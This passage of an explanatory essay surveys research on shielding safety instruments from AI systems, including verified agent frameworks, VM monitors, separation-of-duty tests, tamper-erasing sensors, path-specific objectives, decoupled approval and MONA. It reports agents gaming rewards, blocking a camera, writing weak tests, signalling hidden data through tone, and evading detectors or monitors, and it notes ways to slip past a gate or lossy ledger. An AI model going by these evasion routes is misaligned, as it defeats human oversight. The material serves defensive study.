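Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small framework whose interface has four kinds of action. The policy allowed the agent to read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny verified each path through the software in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. The test covered only two workflows and four runs in total, and production frameworks have much wider interfaces.

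Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, which creates another separation-of-duties problem. A model that can see the code may write a "safety property" that only describes what the code already does, so the normal procedure hides the code from the model while it writes the property. In a comparison without this restriction, the model sometimes left a field of the record unused, and the safety condition was true only because there was nothing to check. The specification still passed all three quality checks. At the vessel, this would be like proving that the log contains no forbidden writes when the software never logs writes.

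Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, would let an AI system write both the code and the proof, but not the proof-checker. This seems sensible, since the checker is effectively another safety instrument, and it can be small. They cite a checker for the Metamath proof language written in 300 lines of Python. People would still have to write the specification, or at least understand it, because a checker can't detect that somebody has proved the wrong property.

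### Effect exclusivity

The theorem is about events in a model of the software. To apply it to a real plant, Moon and Varshney have to assume what they call *effect exclusivity*, meaning that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the typed interface and appears in the model as a boundary event. The proof does not establish this. If the computer running the framework is also connected to the transmitter's maintenance network, and the agent can start a program that uses the connection, the transmitter is unprotected even though the proof is still valid. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly require the world model to include every relevant effect.

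Moon and Varshney list many things that can break effect exclusivity, including direct calls to Python, file or network access outside the interface, operating system bugs and hardware faults. They recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which uses the operating system or a virtual machine to restrict what a program can reach. Sandboxes have flaws too, and Moon and Varshney mention a recently disclosed Linux kernel vulnerability that had existed for nearly a decade.

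The interface also has to be narrow. If the permitted actions include "run this shell command", the system can do anything the shell can do, and the interface guarantees very little. A heater controller can probably manage with three or four kinds of action. A coding agent, whose safety instruments are logs and test graders, usually needs to write and run its own programs, so a short list of actions would make it much less useful.

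An alternative for such agents is to put the checkpoint around the whole computer. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs an unmodified agent in a virtual machine, with a monitor outside it on the channels for files, network traffic and the user's terminal. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts written by the agent all reach the monitor as the same kinds of operation, so the monitor doesn't need a complete list of the agent's tools. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes through the monitor. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside.

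These guarantees depend on three assumptions, which together do the work of effect exclusivity:

- The monitored channels are the only ways out of the virtual machine.
- The company that supplies the model does not collude with the attacker. The monitor logs traffic to that company but lets it through.
- The host computer and the monitor are correct and trustworthy.

Hempel and colleagues do not consider escapes from the virtual machine, covert channels or attacks on availability. The second assumption is awkward for an access ban, because the acting AI system may itself be the adversary, and the open channel leads to wherever its model is running. They note that running the model inside the virtual machine removes the need for this assumption. The monitor also doesn't check changes to the virtual machine's own system files, so a log or grader kept among them would be unprotected.

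A monitor at this level can detect file operations and network requests, but not their purpose. This is a serious problem when judging whether an email is legitimate. It matters less for an access ban, because a rule like "refuse every write to the grader's folder" can be applied without judging purpose. In KAIROS, a language model or a person decides the cases that the written policy leaves open, but neither can override a rule that forbids something.

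On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the material that an agent reads, KAIROS reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. This is weak evidence of how well it would enforce an access ban, because Hempel and colleagues deliberately left out rules that forbid actions, and they ran the benchmark on simulated tools through an adapter instead of a real virtual machine. The delay they measured at the real boundary was small, about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request.

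### A test with four separate roles

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a working arrangement against a collection of attacks. The arrangement divides the work among four roles. A planner drafts each action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks for human approval. An executor with the necessary privileges runs only what the gate has approved. An auditor later reviews a ledger of everything that happened. Each approval applies to the exact bytes the gate reviewed, and the executor accepts it only once.

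The benchmark has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a dangerous operation, 31 attempts to change an action after approval or misuse an approval, and 32 deliberate faults such as a missing policy file. Jing compared eight variants of the system. The main results concern the 117 disguised operations that could have run, and five of the variants show the pattern.

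| Variant | Disguised dangerous actions that got through | Ordinary tasks wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, no checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that inspects the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles, plus a check that the approved file is unchanged | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, plus the operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Separating the roles helped a lot, but nearly a third of the disguised actions still got through without the sandbox. Adding only the sandbox stopped 27 of those 36. The check on approved files made no difference to these cases because it addresses a different problem. Among attacks that tampered with actions or approvals, it raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

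The 7.7% figure is less reliable than it looks because it comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave, and only some of the cases were run against the real sandbox. Of the 66 real attempts that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect. The match is largely a coincidence, since the model had not predicted success for any of those five. Only one of them escaped the sandbox. A direct comparison gives better evidence that the sandbox matters. Across 88 pairs of runs, switching it off changed 45 outcomes from refused to executed and none from executed to refused.

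The 11.1% is six of the 54 ordinary tasks. The first figure was 20.4%, but Jing found on review that the model of the sandbox had misclassified five harmless reads as writes. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.2% to 22.2%. The gate refused none of the ordinary tasks. All six refusals happened because the gate permitted work in places where the sandbox did not, so better configuration might prevent some of them.

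Jing also tested whether it is enough to tell a model to seek approval before doing anything dangerous. Three hosted models received this instruction and judged 150 of the cases five times each. Together they let through 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones. At the setting meant to minimise randomness, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

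These figures probably make the instruction look worse than it was. The study's main results count a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that the agent might approve its own request, so a model that asked first, as instructed, would count as failing. The same rule applies to the four-role system and may help explain its 23.0% "false allow" rate with the sandbox on. That rate matches 17 of the 74 openly dangerous operations, and is worse than the rate for disguised ones. Even so, the instruction did not work reliably, and nothing outside the model would have enforced it.

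A rate of 7.7% is high for a safety instrument. The gate follows fixed rules, so an attempt that works once will presumably work again. It may therefore be more accurate to say that nine of the 117 routes are open than that each attempt has a 7.7% chance of succeeding. An AI system that tried the routes in random order would have a better than even chance of finding an open one within nine attempts. The ledger would record the refusals, but that helps only if someone notices them and steps in quickly.

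The ledger lost 9.66% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. These losses happened without any tampering, so an AI system could have hidden some of its actions by generating enough simultaneous activity. A file lock stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower. Jing found four defects in the implementation, all by running the benchmark rather than reviewing the design. One defect made the system refuse more than it should have, which looked like extra security in the overall figures.

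This preprint by a single independent researcher, submitted to the IEEE (an engineering society and publisher), tests one Windows machine. It does not cover collusion between several agents, side channels (leaks through things like timing), compromised suppliers, or cases where the agent asks for wider access and a person agrees.

Another limitation is that the study takes for granted an access ban on its own instruments, since it assumes that the agent cannot modify the gate, the policy or the ledger. With the sandbox off, two test actions reached the live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored. The assumption therefore depends heavily on the sandbox.

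### Wires, seals and keys

A software barrier usually runs on the same machine as the thing it confines, whereas physical separation can remove the connection between an AI system and its safety instruments. If the shutdown transmitter has its own wires to a relay, and the relay cuts power to the heater directly, no command on the control network can reach the transmitter or the relay. A separate power supply stops the AI system from disabling the transmitter by overloading a shared one. Engineers normally also design the relay to need current to keep the heater on, so a cut wire or failed power supply brings the vessel to a safe state.

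The company will still want the transmitter's readings in its log. A one-way data link, often an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other, can carry them out without carrying anything back in. Even clever software on the receiving side can't send data back, because that end has no light source. The link should feed the log and not the AI system, which could otherwise work out when the transmitter is blind. However, the contractor can't recalibrate the transmitter through the link and has to visit it.

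A numbered seal on the transmitter's housing shows if someone has opened it, but doesn't stop them from doing so. Its usefulness depends on the inspections. If the contractor checks the seal once a year, a break at a random moment goes unnoticed for six months on average.

A key switch is stronger because the device accepts new settings only while the key is in the programming position. If the contractor needs that position for two hours a year, the digital route to Θ is open about 0.02% of the time. That figure assumes the contractor turns the key back afterwards.

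In 2017, intruders entered the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and installed malware, later named Triton, on its safety controllers, the computers that shut the process down when it becomes dangerous. The controllers had a key switch to prevent reprogramming during normal operation, but according to public accounts, staff had left it in the programming position, which let the intruders change the controllers' software remotely. The attack was discovered after some of the controllers detected a fault and shut part of the plant down.

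No AI system was involved in the attack, but the lesson applies to AI systems too. The switch still worked, but the way people operated the plant had already removed its protection, so the attackers didn't have to defeat it. An inspector who drew the causal graph from the design documents would have missed an arrow that existed in practice. Tegmark and Omohundro give an even simpler example, citing the claim that for 15 years the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was eight zeros. An alarm could report when a switch's key is in the wrong position, but somebody would have to maintain the alarm.

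### Sensors that erase their keys

A one-way link protects the transmitter, but not the readings after they leave it. Cryptographic signatures can help protect those readings. The sensor uses a secret key to attach a signature to each reading. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. If the AI system changed 11 bar to 8 bar in the log, the signature would no longer match the reading.

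The signature shows where a reading came from, but not that it is correct. Someone who opened the housing and lowered the zero point would get false readings with valid signatures. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss *zeroisation*, in which a device deletes its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. They also want signatures to authenticate information about physical systems. A sensor that combined the two ideas would lose its ability to sign readings when someone opened it. If the shutdown system stops the vessel whenever a reading is unsigned, opening the sensor causes a shutdown instead of a believable false reading.

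The device first has to detect the attack. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure, with a precise rule for when to warn the network and when to delete information. They would like a proof that the device detects every physically possible attack, but present this as a research problem that engineers cannot yet solve. Detection may also not matter if the AI system can distort the reading from outside the housing, for example with process heat.

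They also warn that self-destructing hardware can enable denial-of-service attacks. If strong vibration makes the transmitter erase its keys, anyone who can shake it can stop the plant. An AI system rewarded for output would have little reason to do this, but one with another goal might. Frequent false alarms would also tempt staff to turn off the detection.

Calibration may require the contractor to open the housing. Someone must then be able to install a new key, and that person could make a tampered sensor look genuine.

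### Does isolation survive growing capability?

Everitt and colleagues expect that a capable agent might get around isolation, and one of their examples shows how. Some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. Each move is a legal input that the designers would have had no reason to forbid, but together the moves can change the program that keeps the score.

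This is a strong objection to barriers supported only by testing. Jing measured a fixed set of attacks, and a more capable AI system may think of others. The Linux flaw also suggests that a sandbox can look sound for years before somebody finds a way through.

Moon and Varshney argue, however, that their guarantee doesn't weaken as models improve, because the proof already covers every action that any model could choose. A more capable AI system can choose better among those actions, but it can't add new ones. Tegmark and Omohundro argue more generally that no amount of intelligence allows a system to do something provably impossible. This seems correct within the modelled boundary. If the game's designers had proved that no sequence of moves could alter the scoring code, and the proof had covered the software that actually ran, the bug could not have existed.

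The proof leaves open whether the specification matches the running system. Moon and Varshney say that this depends on engineering effort and not on the AI system's capability, which is only partly right. The number of routes that the specification leaves out depends on the engineers, but the number that an AI system can find and use also depends on its capability. If a plant has ten such routes, a weak system might find none of them and a strong one eight, although the proof is the same in both cases. A company that upgrades its AI system can therefore keep the proof, but it should search again for routes that the proof doesn't cover.

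Tegmark and Omohundro use a theorem of Gödel's to argue that if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated in some way, which a powerful AI system may well find. Even if this argument is right, a proof rules out violations only in the mathematical model. They acknowledge this limit for hardware, and their open problems include how to bound the errors engineers make when they describe a physical device as a computation.

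The agent designs that Everitt and colleagues prefer to isolation also depend on a boundary, because they assume that the agent's reward function and predictive model affect the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption resembles effect exclusivity and could fail for similar reasons.

The strength of the reply therefore depends on how easily people can inspect the boundary. A controller with one outgoing wire and one kind of command has far fewer places where an unmodelled route could exist than a general-purpose computer with a shell, a network connection and millions of lines of system software. A proof about the framework running on such a computer rules out only some of those routes.

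## Influence through the surroundings of an instrument

An AI system with no access to an instrument's settings can still control what the instrument measures. Suppose the pressure vessel has a temperature probe in its wall, near the inlet for cold raw material, and the shutdown system also cuts the heat when the probe gets too hot. The AI system controls how the raw material flows. If it steers more of the flow past the probe, the probe stays cool while the far side of the vessel overheats. Θ has not changed, and the probe still gives the correct temperature at its tip. The error is treating that temperature as representative of the whole vessel.

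Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the program that computes a reward from *RF-input tampering* (RF stands for reward function), which is inappropriate influence on the information that the program receives about the world. An access ban covers the picture held in front of a camera and the trick with the probe only if Θ includes the instrument's surroundings. But the probe's surroundings include the flow, and an AI system that is not allowed to change the flow can hardly run the vessel.

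An actor can get misleading readings from an intact instrument in other ways. It can put something between the instrument and what it measures, such as a box in front of a camera. It can save forbidden behaviour for times when nobody is measuring, for which it only needs to know the measurement schedule. It can also recognise a test and behave well until the test is over.

Light, sound or radio waves can sometimes produce a sensor reading without the event that normally causes it. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents connected to physical equipment, warns that generative models can now invent sensor inputs that are physically consistent and get past standard anomaly detectors. It argues that detectors alone should not make the decisions in safety-critical systems.

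### Clean air on the monitored days

Companies and governments have done most of these things to instruments that worked correctly. In 2015, US regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road. The laboratory equipment was accurate, and independent researchers found the difference by measuring exhaust on the road.

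The statistics are better for air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) checks whether counties meet national limits on airborne particles, and many of its monitoring sites run only every sixth day, which costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with about $41,000 for daily monitoring. The EPA publishes the monitoring dates before the year begins, so anyone can look up when those monitors will be off.

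*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used NASA satellite estimates of the particles in the whole column of air over each area to find out what happens on the other five days. The study covers 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. On average, the air was 1.6% more polluted on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, which is about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

Little else runs on a six-day cycle, so coincidence is unlikely. Zou found no such gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors for pollutants without a regulatory limit. When a six-day site closed, the gap of about 2.1% around it disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on the formerly monitored days. This suggests that polluters had been cutting emissions on those days, not just moving them to other days.

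The gap was much larger, at more than 7%, after a month in which a county's fine particles averaged more than the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. It was undetectable when pollution was far below the limit. If the gap stayed at 7% and a county's monitor averaged exactly 15, the true average would be about 15.9, assuming that air at ground level followed the satellite's measurements.

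Local governments appear to have contributed to the gap. Across 346 reporting areas, they were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy. But the extra warnings number only about 100 of 6,232, so they probably explain little of the gap.

Cleaning up only around the monitor also has precedents. Zou cites Auffhammer, Bento and Lowe (2009) and Bento, Freedman and Lang (2015), who found that US local governments targeted areas that broke the limit and made the air cleaner near the monitors that recorded the violations. That may be good policy, since many people live near monitors, but the readings then overstate the improvement in the rest of the county. In China, *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) examines cities that give contracts to the firms assigned to run their monitors, and finds that air pollution drops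 around the time of signing. Because the cities could be influencing the operators, pollution figures alone cannot show whether anybody cleaned the air.

Some local governments also seem to switch monitors off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 US monitors for shutdowns that coincided with a county's own air-quality alerts. They found clusters of monitors with similar suspicious behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. Banning local governments from accessing the monitors would have prevented those shutdowns, because switching off a monitor changes its settings. The ban would not have prevented the six-day gap, because creating it required no access to the monitors.

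### Removing the motive

Zou's gap disappeared when no penalty depended on the readings. This suggests that if engineers can't remove an AI system's access, they could instead train the system so that it gains nothing from misleading the instrument.

Farquhar and colleagues, in their work on path-specific objectives, first identify the *delicate* parts of the world. A delicate state is *subtle*, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for, and *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate action can easily cause harm through it. The flow pattern around the probe is a plausible example. An engineer would struggle to list every acceptable pattern, and an AI system acting to keep the probe cool could exploit whatever the list left out.

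In a causal graph, an AI system can have an incentive to control a variable only if a directed path runs from its action through that variable to its reward. At the vessel, such a path runs from the feed valve to the flow around the probe, then to the reading, the shutdown and the amount of product. Designers can't cut this path in the plant, but they can remove it from the calculation that scores the AI system's actions.

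To do this, they choose a default action ā and work out how the delicate state Z would have developed under it. They then score each possible action a by the reward it would have earned if everything else had responded to a while Z had followed ā:

score(a) = expected reward under action a, with Z set to Z(ā).

Ordinary training would use Z(a), the delicate state that the action actually produces. Suppose normal heat earns 10 units a day, extra heat earns 12, and a shutdown cuts the day's earnings to 0. The default action is normal heat with an even flow.

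| Action | Ordinary score | Score with the flow pattern held at its default | Score with the probe's temperature held at its default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal heat, even flow | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Extra heat, even flow | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Extra heat, cold flow steered past the probe | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Under the ordinary score, the best choice is to overheat the vessel and steer the flow to cool the probe. If the designers instead calculate the score with the flow pattern held at its default, steering the flow doesn't raise the score, because overheating with an even flow leads to a shutdown. The best choice is then normal heat.

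The designers have to choose the delicate state carefully, though. If they hold the probe's temperature at its default instead, the score is calculated as if the probe were cool, whatever the AI system does. This removes the motive to cheat, but it also removes the penalty for overheating, so extra heat becomes the best choice even when the flow is uniform.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest several ways to estimate the default. The most principled is to simulate what a trusted policy would have done. Designers can also use a rule for how the delicate state normally changes, or hold the state at its current value.

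In one example of the method, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does this and scores 10. If the score is instead calculated as if the person were still on the path, the agent gains nothing by pushing, so it goes the long way round and scores 1. If it pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short path. The agent can still respond to changes in the delicate state, which here is the person's position, but it has no reason to cause them.

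### Harm without a motive

An AI system can still disturb a delicate state as a side effect of its work. For example, the vessel's controller may change the flow to improve the product and accidentally cool the probe. The method therefore needs a third condition, that the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not intended to influence it are unlikely to do harm.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a case in which this condition fails. In their simulation, a recommendation system shows articles to users, who grow more interested in the topics they see. Treating the users' preferences as delicate slowed the drift in those preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. They acknowledge that stability seems hard to prove, whereas one harmful example is enough to disprove it. For the probe, an engineer would have to show that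 it stays representative of the vessel across the ordinary range of flows.

The score is also difficult to measure. It depends on what would happen if the vessel responded to one action by the AI system while the flow around the probe responded to a different one. No experiment can apply both actions at once, and when effects last more than one time step, experiments generally can't identify the score at all. A simulator can estimate it, but the estimate is only as accurate as the simulator. An inaccurate estimate still removes the incentive if it doesn't depend on the AI system's action, but it may lead the system to do its job badly.

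### Movable blocks in REALab

An early experiment deliberately left the instrument within the agent's reach to test whether a change in training alone would prevent tampering. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a simulated three-dimensional world in which agents collect apples. The agent receives its feedback as a number, represented by the distance between two blocks, and it can change that number by pushing or carrying a block.

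*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses this world to test a method in which a supervisor rates how good actions are for the long run. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one and asks the supervisor to rate the other.

To see why this helps, suppose fetching an apple deserves a rating of 1 and moving the blocks deserves 0, but moving the blocks adds 100 to whatever rating arrives next. An agent rated on the action it takes gets 100 for moving the blocks and only 1 for fetching. If the ratings are decoupled and the agent moves the blocks in 30% of steps, the false addition averages 30 whichever action it asks about. Fetching then gets 31 on average and moving the blocks gets 30, the same margin as in the deserved ratings. In the terms of path-specific objectives, the default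 action is another draw from the agent's own policy.

The results below are for the task of unlocking a door to reach a large apple. The two approval methods use policy gradients, a standard way to train neural networks from rewards.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
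| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward through a channel that the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training on approval. Agents trained this way consider only the rating for the current step, so they have no reason to walk over to the blocks, although they throw a block if they pass close to one. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The final 6% is probably accidental, because an agent with nothing to gain from the blocks disturbed them just as often. Kumar and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the blocks in working order.

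Punishing an agent when a detector catches it tampering can teach the agent to evade the detector. In a test on a separate agent, the detector caught all of the tampering. But the agent that trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The evidence for decoupled approval has weaknesses. Most methods had only two training runs, and the approval came from a neural network that had learned from the true rewards, which a real supervisor would not have. The proof also assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount. If an AI system persuaded its supervisor to like block-moving in particular, decoupling would not protect against that persuasion.

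### A box in front of a camera

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which the instrument stays intact. An agent on a small grid can push two boxes into a hole for one point each. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can score twice.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training credits an action with all the reward that follows from it, so blocking the camera gets credit for the second box. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's opinion of whether it will be useful later. Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward, and the overseer has no reason to approve it. The agent gets credit for long-term plans only when the overseer can see why they would be useful, so nobody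 has to recognise the trick.

The agent behaved as intended when trained to look one step ahead, but learned to block the camera when trained to look far enough ahead. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the released data that, in a neural-network version, ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and intended behaviour in 7.7%, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% for MONA. However, the approval used in MONA came from a policy that already did the task correctly, so the overseer effectively had the answer.

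Heath then replaced this perfect approval with learned predictions. The best run showed no hacking but only 11.9% intended behaviour. It used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have avoided hacking only because it had learned very little.

The MONA paper also reports an experiment in which a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes test cases for a program and then writes the program. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which poor programs could pass. The grader worked as designed, but the model had influenced its input. Under MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests and higher on a separate set of good ones.

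The overseer has to base approval on the plan and not on its outcome. In another experiment, a language model summarised loan applications and was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality. Part of its approval depended on the loan decision that a frozen model made from each summary. The summarising model learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, and hacking returned despite the short horizon. Similarly, an overseer who rates the vessel's controller on the day's output would reward it for cooling the probe.

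Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not prevent a hack that earns its reward within a single step. If one command both raised the heat and steered the cold flow past the probe, the controller could collect the extra output at once. They advise designers to make each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. Designers who use MONA also give up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. MONA removes only the incentive that training creates, so a model might still pursue a hack for reasons that its training did not directly reward.

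### Unexpected times and places

Since an AI system may have a motive that its designers failed to remove, the instruments also need to be harder to mislead. The simplest way to do this is to keep the timing of measurements secret. Suppose an inspector checks the whole vessel on one day in six and the AI system overheats it on ten days. If the inspection calendar is published, the AI system can avoid every check. If the inspector instead decides each morning at random, with a one-in-six chance of checking, the average number of inspections stays the same, but the probability of catching at least one of the ten days is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%. According to Zou, the EPA chose a fixed cycle as a compromise between representative measurements and the administrative cost of a random schedule.

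More frequent measurement also seems to help. Sites that measured every third day had a gap of less than 0.3%, which was not statistically significant, although Zou found a significant gap at the sites in this group that were far from any daily monitor.

The AI system must not be able to tell when a check is coming. A visitor's booking or a sensor drawing power could reveal that one is about to start. The check itself can also be recognisable, as emissions tests were to Volkswagen's software. A check therefore has to look like ordinary operation to the AI system, or measure something that has already happened, such as heat damage to the vessel wall. Random checks are better at catching repeated misconduct than at preventing a single disaster, so a vessel that could burst the first time the system misbehaves also needs continuous measurement.

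Secret placement works in a similar way. Suppose there are 20 possible positions for a probe, and the AI system can keep any four of them cool while the rest overheat. If there are three probes and the system knows where they are, it can hide the overheating from all of them. If the engineer chooses the positions at random and keeps them secret, the chance that all three probes are in the four cool positions is 4 in 1,140, or about 0.35%. Random placement is much weaker against a small hot spot. If only four positions overheat, three random probes have a 51% chance of including at least one. The AI system must also not see the individual readings, or it could work out the positions by changing the flow and watching which probes respond.

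An engineer can also test the connection between an instrument and its surroundings by *active probing*, which means causing a small, known change and checking that the reading responds correctly. A tiny heater beside the temperature probe could switch on at random times. A strong cold flow would carry the heat away, so the probe would warm less than expected. In the grid world, a light flashing at random inside the hole would show whether the hole was still visible to the camera. The pattern has to be unpredictable, because an AI system that could predict it might imitate the correct response. The test also covers only the path between the source of the change and the sensor, so a flash beside the camera would not reveal a box further away.

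Such tests can take too long to run inside a control loop. Hatami and colleagues describe a check that authenticates a recording by the hum of the electricity grid and needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal, whereas a protective relay on that grid may work on a cycle of 4 milliseconds. Engineers would therefore have to use a check like this outside the loop, for example when they install a sensor or verify an operator's command.

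## Assigning calibration and repair to an independent party

Under an access ban, a maintainer has to choose the secret probe positions, fit the test heaters and recalibrate the transmitter. Maintainers can also make mistakes or cheat, and the usual remedy is to separate duties again within the maintenance work.

*On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, 2007) quotes Clark and Wilson's reason for relying on separation: "computers do not normally have direct sensors to monitor the real world". Companies therefore split each purchase among several people. The pressure vessel does have a sensor, but the control computer can't check whether its readings are right, so the people who look after the sensor need to split their work in the same way.

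### One calibration from start to finish

Suppose the contractor sends two technicians, A and B, to calibrate the shutdown transmitter, which cuts the heat at 10 bar. The plant's engineer holds the key that allows changes to the settings. The three could reasonably divide the work as follows.

| Step | Who acts | Who checks | What the AI system may see or request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | The engineer sets the date | The safety manager receives a list of overdue tests | Sees a few hours' notice; may request an earlier test but not a later one |
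| Isolating the transmitter | A locks off the heater and closes the valve between vessel and transmitter | B confirms both | Sees that the vessel is out of service |
| Applying a reference | A applies known pressures with a hand pump and records the readings | B reads the reference gauge separately | Nothing |
| Adjusting | A corrects the zero point | The engineer approves the change and supplies the key | Nothing |
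| Testing | B repeats the known pressures with a second gauge and goes past 10 bar | The engineer watches the shutdown relay open | Nothing |
| Signing off | The engineer compares the results with the permitted error and signs | The safety manager reviews a sample of records | Nothing |
| Returning to service | A opens the valve, returns the key and unlocks the heater | B confirms each action and fits a new seal | Sees that the vessel is available |

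The AI system needs enough notice of a test to cool the vessel gradually, but more notice would help it save hazards for the last days before the test. The engineer should also vary the test date by a few weeks, because the system could work out a fixed date from last year's stop.

Taken literally, the path rule would forbid the AI system from even requesting an earlier test. An engineer might still allow such requests, since the system may detect a problem. A request can only add a test, although every visit is another chance to make a mistake.

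A has to record the readings before adjusting anything. If A adjusts first, nobody can find out how far the transmitter had drifted, and the company loses the data behind its 0.4% estimate. B uses a second gauge because a faulty gauge would otherwise give both technicians the same wrong reading.

### The rule as a list of forbidden combinations

Call one calibration of one transmitter a job. Let D(u, j) be the set of duties that party u performs on job j, and let F be a list of combinations that no party may hold. The rule is that for every party u, every job j and every combination C in F,

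C ⊄ D(u, j).

No party may perform all the duties in a forbidden combination on the same job. For the vessel, the set of forbidden combinations, F, contains {adjust, test}, {adjust, sign off}, {test, sign off} and {return to service, confirm the return}. It also pairs "run the vessel" with each maintenance duty. Since the AI system runs the vessel, it can't perform any of the maintenance duties, and neither can the shift operators.

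Li and colleagues use a slightly different form, which sets a minimum number of people. Their policy lists the n permissions a task requires and a number k, and it holds if no group of k − 1 people together has all n permissions. In their example, buying goods involves placing the order, recording the invoice, confirming the delivery and authorising payment. The company wants at least three people involved, with different people placing the order and authorising payment. One person can therefore do two of the harmless steps. At the vessel, requiring three people for adjusting, testing and signing off has the same effect as forbidding anyone to do two of them.

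### Fixed roles or a fresh division for each job

Under fixed separation, a person who adjusts transmitters never tests them. Under separation per job, a technician may adjust the transmitter on one vessel and test the one on another, but may not do both on the same job.

Separation per job needs fewer people. If the company wants cover for one absence in each of the three duties, fixed roles require six people. Four would be enough under separation per job, provided that each is qualified for all three duties. But the system has to keep a history of who did what on every job and consult it before each step, and that history is one more record to protect. Two technicians who regularly test each other's work may also become lenient.

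An inspector can check fixed separation from the access list alone, which makes it look simpler. Li and colleagues point out, however, that it has a loophole when people change roles. Suppose a technician adjusts the transmitter on Monday and moves to the testing team on Tuesday, losing the permission to adjust. On Wednesday the technician tests Monday's adjustment. The access list was correct every day, yet one person did both steps. The company can prevent this by closing all of a technician's open jobs before the technician changes roles, or by keeping a history of those jobs.

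They also criticise a feature that the US standard for role-based access control calls "dynamic separation of duty". It stops a user from activating two conflicting roles in the same session, but the user can log out, log in again under the other role and finish the task alone. An engineer who buys software with this feature might reasonably but wrongly think that it separates duties for each job.

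Fixed separation seems clearly better for the acting AI system. The system should never have maintenance duties on its own vessel, and this rule shouldn't depend on a job history that the system might find a way to alter.

### How hard it is to check an access policy

In large organisations, people usually get permissions through roles, and roles can inherit permissions from other roles. Li and colleagues prove that checking whether such an arrangement satisfies a set of separation policies is *coNP-complete*. Once someone has named the people involved in a violation, it is easy to confirm by adding up their permissions. But no known algorithm can quickly rule out violations in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one is possible.

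The proof uses the set-covering problem, which asks whether a limited number of given sets can together include every item on a list. The items are permissions, and each set contains the permissions one person holds. A policy that requires k people fails exactly when some k − 1 people together hold every permission on the list.

The difficulty grows with k. For k = 2, a program only has to check each person separately. With 200 people and k = 3, it has to check 19,900 pairs, which is trivial for a computer. With k = 6, it has to check about 2.5 billion groups of five. One calibration needs two or three people, so this result is only a minor obstacle at the vessel.

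Companies often avoid the direct check by declaring certain roles mutually exclusive, such as "adjuster" and "tester". A program can quickly confirm that nobody holds two excluded roles, but Li and colleagues prove that checking whether the exclusions are sufficient is also coNP-complete. This holds even in what they consider the simplest case, where each exclusion covers two roles and the policy only forbids any one person from holding every permission. That case is equivalent to a logic puzzle in which each role is a yes-or-no choice, each permission requires at least one of several roles, and each exclusion forbids a pair. Li and colleagues note that programs for solving such puzzles, called SAT solvers, work well in practice.

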